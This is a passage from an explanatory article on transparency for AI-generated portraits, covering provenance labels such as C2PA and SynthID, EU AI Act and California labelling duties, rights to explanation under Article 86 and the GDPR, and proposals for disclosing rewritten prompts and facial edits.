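A developer must therefore disclose whether the data included personal information, which is more than a general promise to reduce it. But the law asks only for a "high-level summary", and a company can comply without naming any photographers or counting the faces in the data. Neither the EU nor the California rules require a breakdown of the people in the pictures by skin tone or sex. Kim and colleagues could read a fully compliant summary and still not know why FLUX.2's baseline leans female. They also couldn't learn from it how much influence any one photograph had, since even full access to the data gives only uncertain estimates.

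### How provenance labels work

A provenance label shows whether AI made or edited a picture, and often whose AI it was. OpenAI attaches two kinds of label to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5.

The first is metadata in a format called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. When the generator finishes a picture, the provider's software writes a short record stating, for example, that an AI model created the picture and which company's software was involved. The software also computes a hash, a string of characters derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes even one pixel without updating the record, a checking tool will report that the hash no longer matches.

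The record is stored in the file's metadata rather than in the visible picture, so it is easily lost, even by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove metadata when they shrink an uploaded photo.

The second label is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. One neural network changes pixels across the picture too faintly for people to see, and a second is trained to detect the pattern. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour marked pictures so that the detector can still recognize the pattern after such changes. A screenshot therefore usually keeps the watermark. Heavy editing can destroy it, as can running the picture through another generator that redraws every pixel, and attackers look for ways to remove it. OpenAI uses both labels because they fail in different circumstances, and acknowledges that there is "no single solution".

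A label found by a checking tool is good evidence that AI was involved. If the tool finds no label, the picture may be a photograph, or it may be a generated picture that lost its labels or never had any.

Even a perfect label would not help the manager find out what lightened her skin in the headshot. The image would carry the same label whatever the cause, and so would one that kept her skin tone and her scar.

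### Who has to mark a picture

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, must ensure that its pictures carry a machine-readable mark. Deployers, who use a system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. People who make pictures for private purposes don't have to label them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rules also apply to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

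If the clinic is in the EU, it may well have to tell visitors to its staff page that AI made the manager's headshot, because it uses the app professionally and the headshot may count as a deepfake. The European Commission explains that a deepfake must closely resemble someone or something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic. The headshot resembles a real employee, and patients will probably take it for a photograph. A hidden watermark would not be enough, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools. Whether the clinic has to label the headshot would depend on context, including what visitors expect from such a page. Even if it does, the law may well not require anyone to tell the manager why the headshot looks different from her.

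The marking duty has an exception for standard editing, which matters a great deal for portraits. According to AI News' *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, a routine photo touch-up doesn't trigger the duty, but a wholesale AI replacement does. A new smile and smoother skin don't fit clearly into either category. Tinder's description of Photo Enhance, for example, sounds like standard editing, yet users reported new teeth. If companies classify such tools by their purpose instead of their results, the changes people are least likely to notice could go unmarked.

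California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, let users add a visible label, and embed a hidden disclosure in every picture. Where feasible, that disclosure must include the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A company that licenses its generator to others must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working.

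The manager could learn from this whose model her app runs on. It would also have helped Moazzam find out how many of the 25 headshot services she tested shared a model.

The table gives the dates from the current texts. The EU dates for marking and for high-risk systems come from the July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, and the Commission's guidance on Article 50.

| Rule | Who must comply | Starting date |
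|---|---|---|
| California training-data summary | Developers of generative AI | January 1, 2026 |
| EU machine-readable marks, new systems | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| EU visible labels on deepfakes | Professional users | August 2, 2026 |
| California hidden disclosures and detection tool | Large providers | August 2, 2026 |
| EU machine-readable marks, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | Providers | December 2, 2026 |
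| California rules on keeping and showing provenance data | Large online platforms | January 1, 2027 |
| EU requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |

The California platform rules address one weakness of metadata, though they don't prevent its loss when someone takes a screenshot. Large social media and file-sharing platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and, where feasible, must not knowingly strip it out.

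### What a label does to the person in the picture

The manager may worry that a label on her headshot will make patients think less of her. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, the experiment with 817 US adults mentioned earlier, tested this. Researchers led by Jacob Long collected stock photographs of 12 people and used the app Remini to make an AI headshot of each. Every participant rated three pictures, each with a caption crediting it to either an AI tool or a photography agency.

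The researchers deliberately made some captions false so they could separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the label. Some participants saw a real photograph captioned as AI-generated, and others saw an AI headshot credited to the agency.

On a 7-point scale, the AI headshots scored 0.21 higher for quality than the photographs, and the AI caption lowered the score by 0.15. An AI headshot labelled as AI therefore scored about the same as a professional photograph credited to a photographer.

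The caption had no significant average effect on judgments of the person. It changed trustworthiness ratings by −0.05 on a 9-point scale (95% confidence interval about −0.27 to 0.17), so a small penalty is possible but a large one is unlikely. The average may hide opposite reactions. Participants who said they knew little about AI rated both the labelled pictures and the people in them lower, while those who said they knew a lot rated them higher. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and advise caution.

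The data are from December 2023, and attitudes to AI pictures may have changed since. The caption revealed only that an AI tool had made the picture from real photos. Participants didn't learn that the tool had altered anybody's face, so the experiment can't show how patients would react to a caption such as "AI lightened this woman's skin".

### Whether Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation

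Article 86 of the AI Act contains a right to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for it and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge unfair decisions, such as those about credit, insurance, jobs and housing, without knowing the reasons. The conditions in the official text, given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, fit those examples much better than an AI-generated headshot.

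There must be **a decision** about the person. The app produced a picture of the manager, but it didn't grant or refuse her anything.

The right applies against the deployer, which is the organization that used the AI system to make the decision, not the company that built it. If she made the headshot for work, the deployer is her own clinic, which knows no more about the app than she does. If she made it privately, nobody counts as a deployer.

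The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Portrait generators are not listed. The biometric systems in Annex III are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or detect their emotions.

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The harm condition depends on her own judgment, which helps her, but a headshot she can delete has no legal effect, and its other effects are usually modest.

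Her claim fails the first three conditions and probably the fourth. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can fully rely on the right before then.

The case would be different if an employer used an AI system to screen applicants and rejected her partly because of her headshot. Recruitment is listed in Annex III and a rejection counts as a decision, so she could ask the employer what role the AI had played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer would explain the rejection but not why her skin was lighter in the headshot.

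### What the GDPR adds

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more promising in some respects because it applies to the company that handles her selfie. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the newer right in Article 86 of the AI Act "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

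Article 22 applies only if a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The headshot probably meets the first condition, since no employee of the company looked at it. The EU's Court of Justice also reads "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score could itself be a decision if a lender relied heavily on the score.

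The main difficulty is again showing that the effect is significant. The manager can reject the headshot before anyone else sees it. A Tinder user whose profile photo changed overnight has a better argument, because strangers were judging the new face before the user had seen it. If an app consistently lightened dark skin and left pale skin alone, a lawyer could also argue that it treated people unequally. These arguments are untested, and most courts would probably consider a bad portrait less serious than a refused loan.

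The Court's ruling of February 27, 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps people who do meet the conditions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

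An image company could meet that last standard without understanding its model's activations. If it had kept the run's records, it could repeat the manager's request with the same seed but a selfie taken in daylight, and report what changed.

The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation and decides what the company must disclose.

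The manager's best option may be a simpler right: Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and this doesn't depend on any decision. That data clearly includes her selfie and headshot. If a chat model looked at the selfie and wrote "a woman in her forties with brown skin and glasses", that description is arguably her personal data too, as is the list of numbers a face-recognition network produced from her face. She could ask for both. Whether the right covers a full rewritten prompt is unsettled, and the company may have already deleted it.

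### When a regulator can ask instead

Under the July 2026 amendment published by EUR-Lex, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and preserve relevant data. Users lack this power, which the Office can use after a complaint. A company that gives incomplete answers during an inspection can face penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

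This applies to systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and to AI within very large online platforms. National authorities handle complaints about a small headshot app that runs on another company's model. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, such as a missing watermark. Lighter skin in a generated picture would not be a breach by itself.

The manager might never see the explanation in any case. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, though it must publish the main content of its decisions on breaches. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI describes a wider trend in which laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information "behind closed doors", and argues that private disclosure can't replace public disclosure. A regulator is a sensible recipient for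 trade secrets, but the customer is a more obvious recipient for the words an app added to their own request.

### Whether the law should require more

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most secretive, so they think new rules are worth considering. BEUC wants consumers to get meaningful explanations whenever AI-driven decisions affect them individually. Narrower rules for pictures of people could require providers to show users the rewritten prompt and give them a record of what an edit changed in a face. These would come closer to answering the manager's question than either of the broader proposals.

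Trade secrecy is a weak reason to hide the rewritten prompt, since OpenAI already returns it to developers. The risk of misuse is a stronger reason if the system has softened a forbidden request, because the new wording could show an abuser where the limits are. A law could let companies withhold text that a safety rule changed, provided they tell the user that a rule applied.

A record of facial edits would add a written list of changes to the side-by-side comparison suggested earlier. The list shouldn't replace the two pictures, because automatic comparison makes mistakes, and lighting would cause some of them. C2PA records can already list editing steps and refer to an earlier version of the picture, so part of the technology needed exists.

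But such a record should not go in the public file. If the clinic posted the headshot with its full history attached, any visitor could learn that the manager has a scar that the app removed. The rewritten prompt could also reveal her age or religion. The app should give these details only to her and leave only the general AI label in the file.

Disclosure could also overload users with information. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* reports that earlier research found viewers often overlook subtle notices on altered images, and users would soon overlook a long report after every birthday card too. Requiring disclosure only for pictures of real people, with one line on the screen and the details behind a link, would avoid most of this problem. It would matter most for automatic edits such as Tinder's, where the user hasn't asked for a new picture and has no reason to look for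 one.
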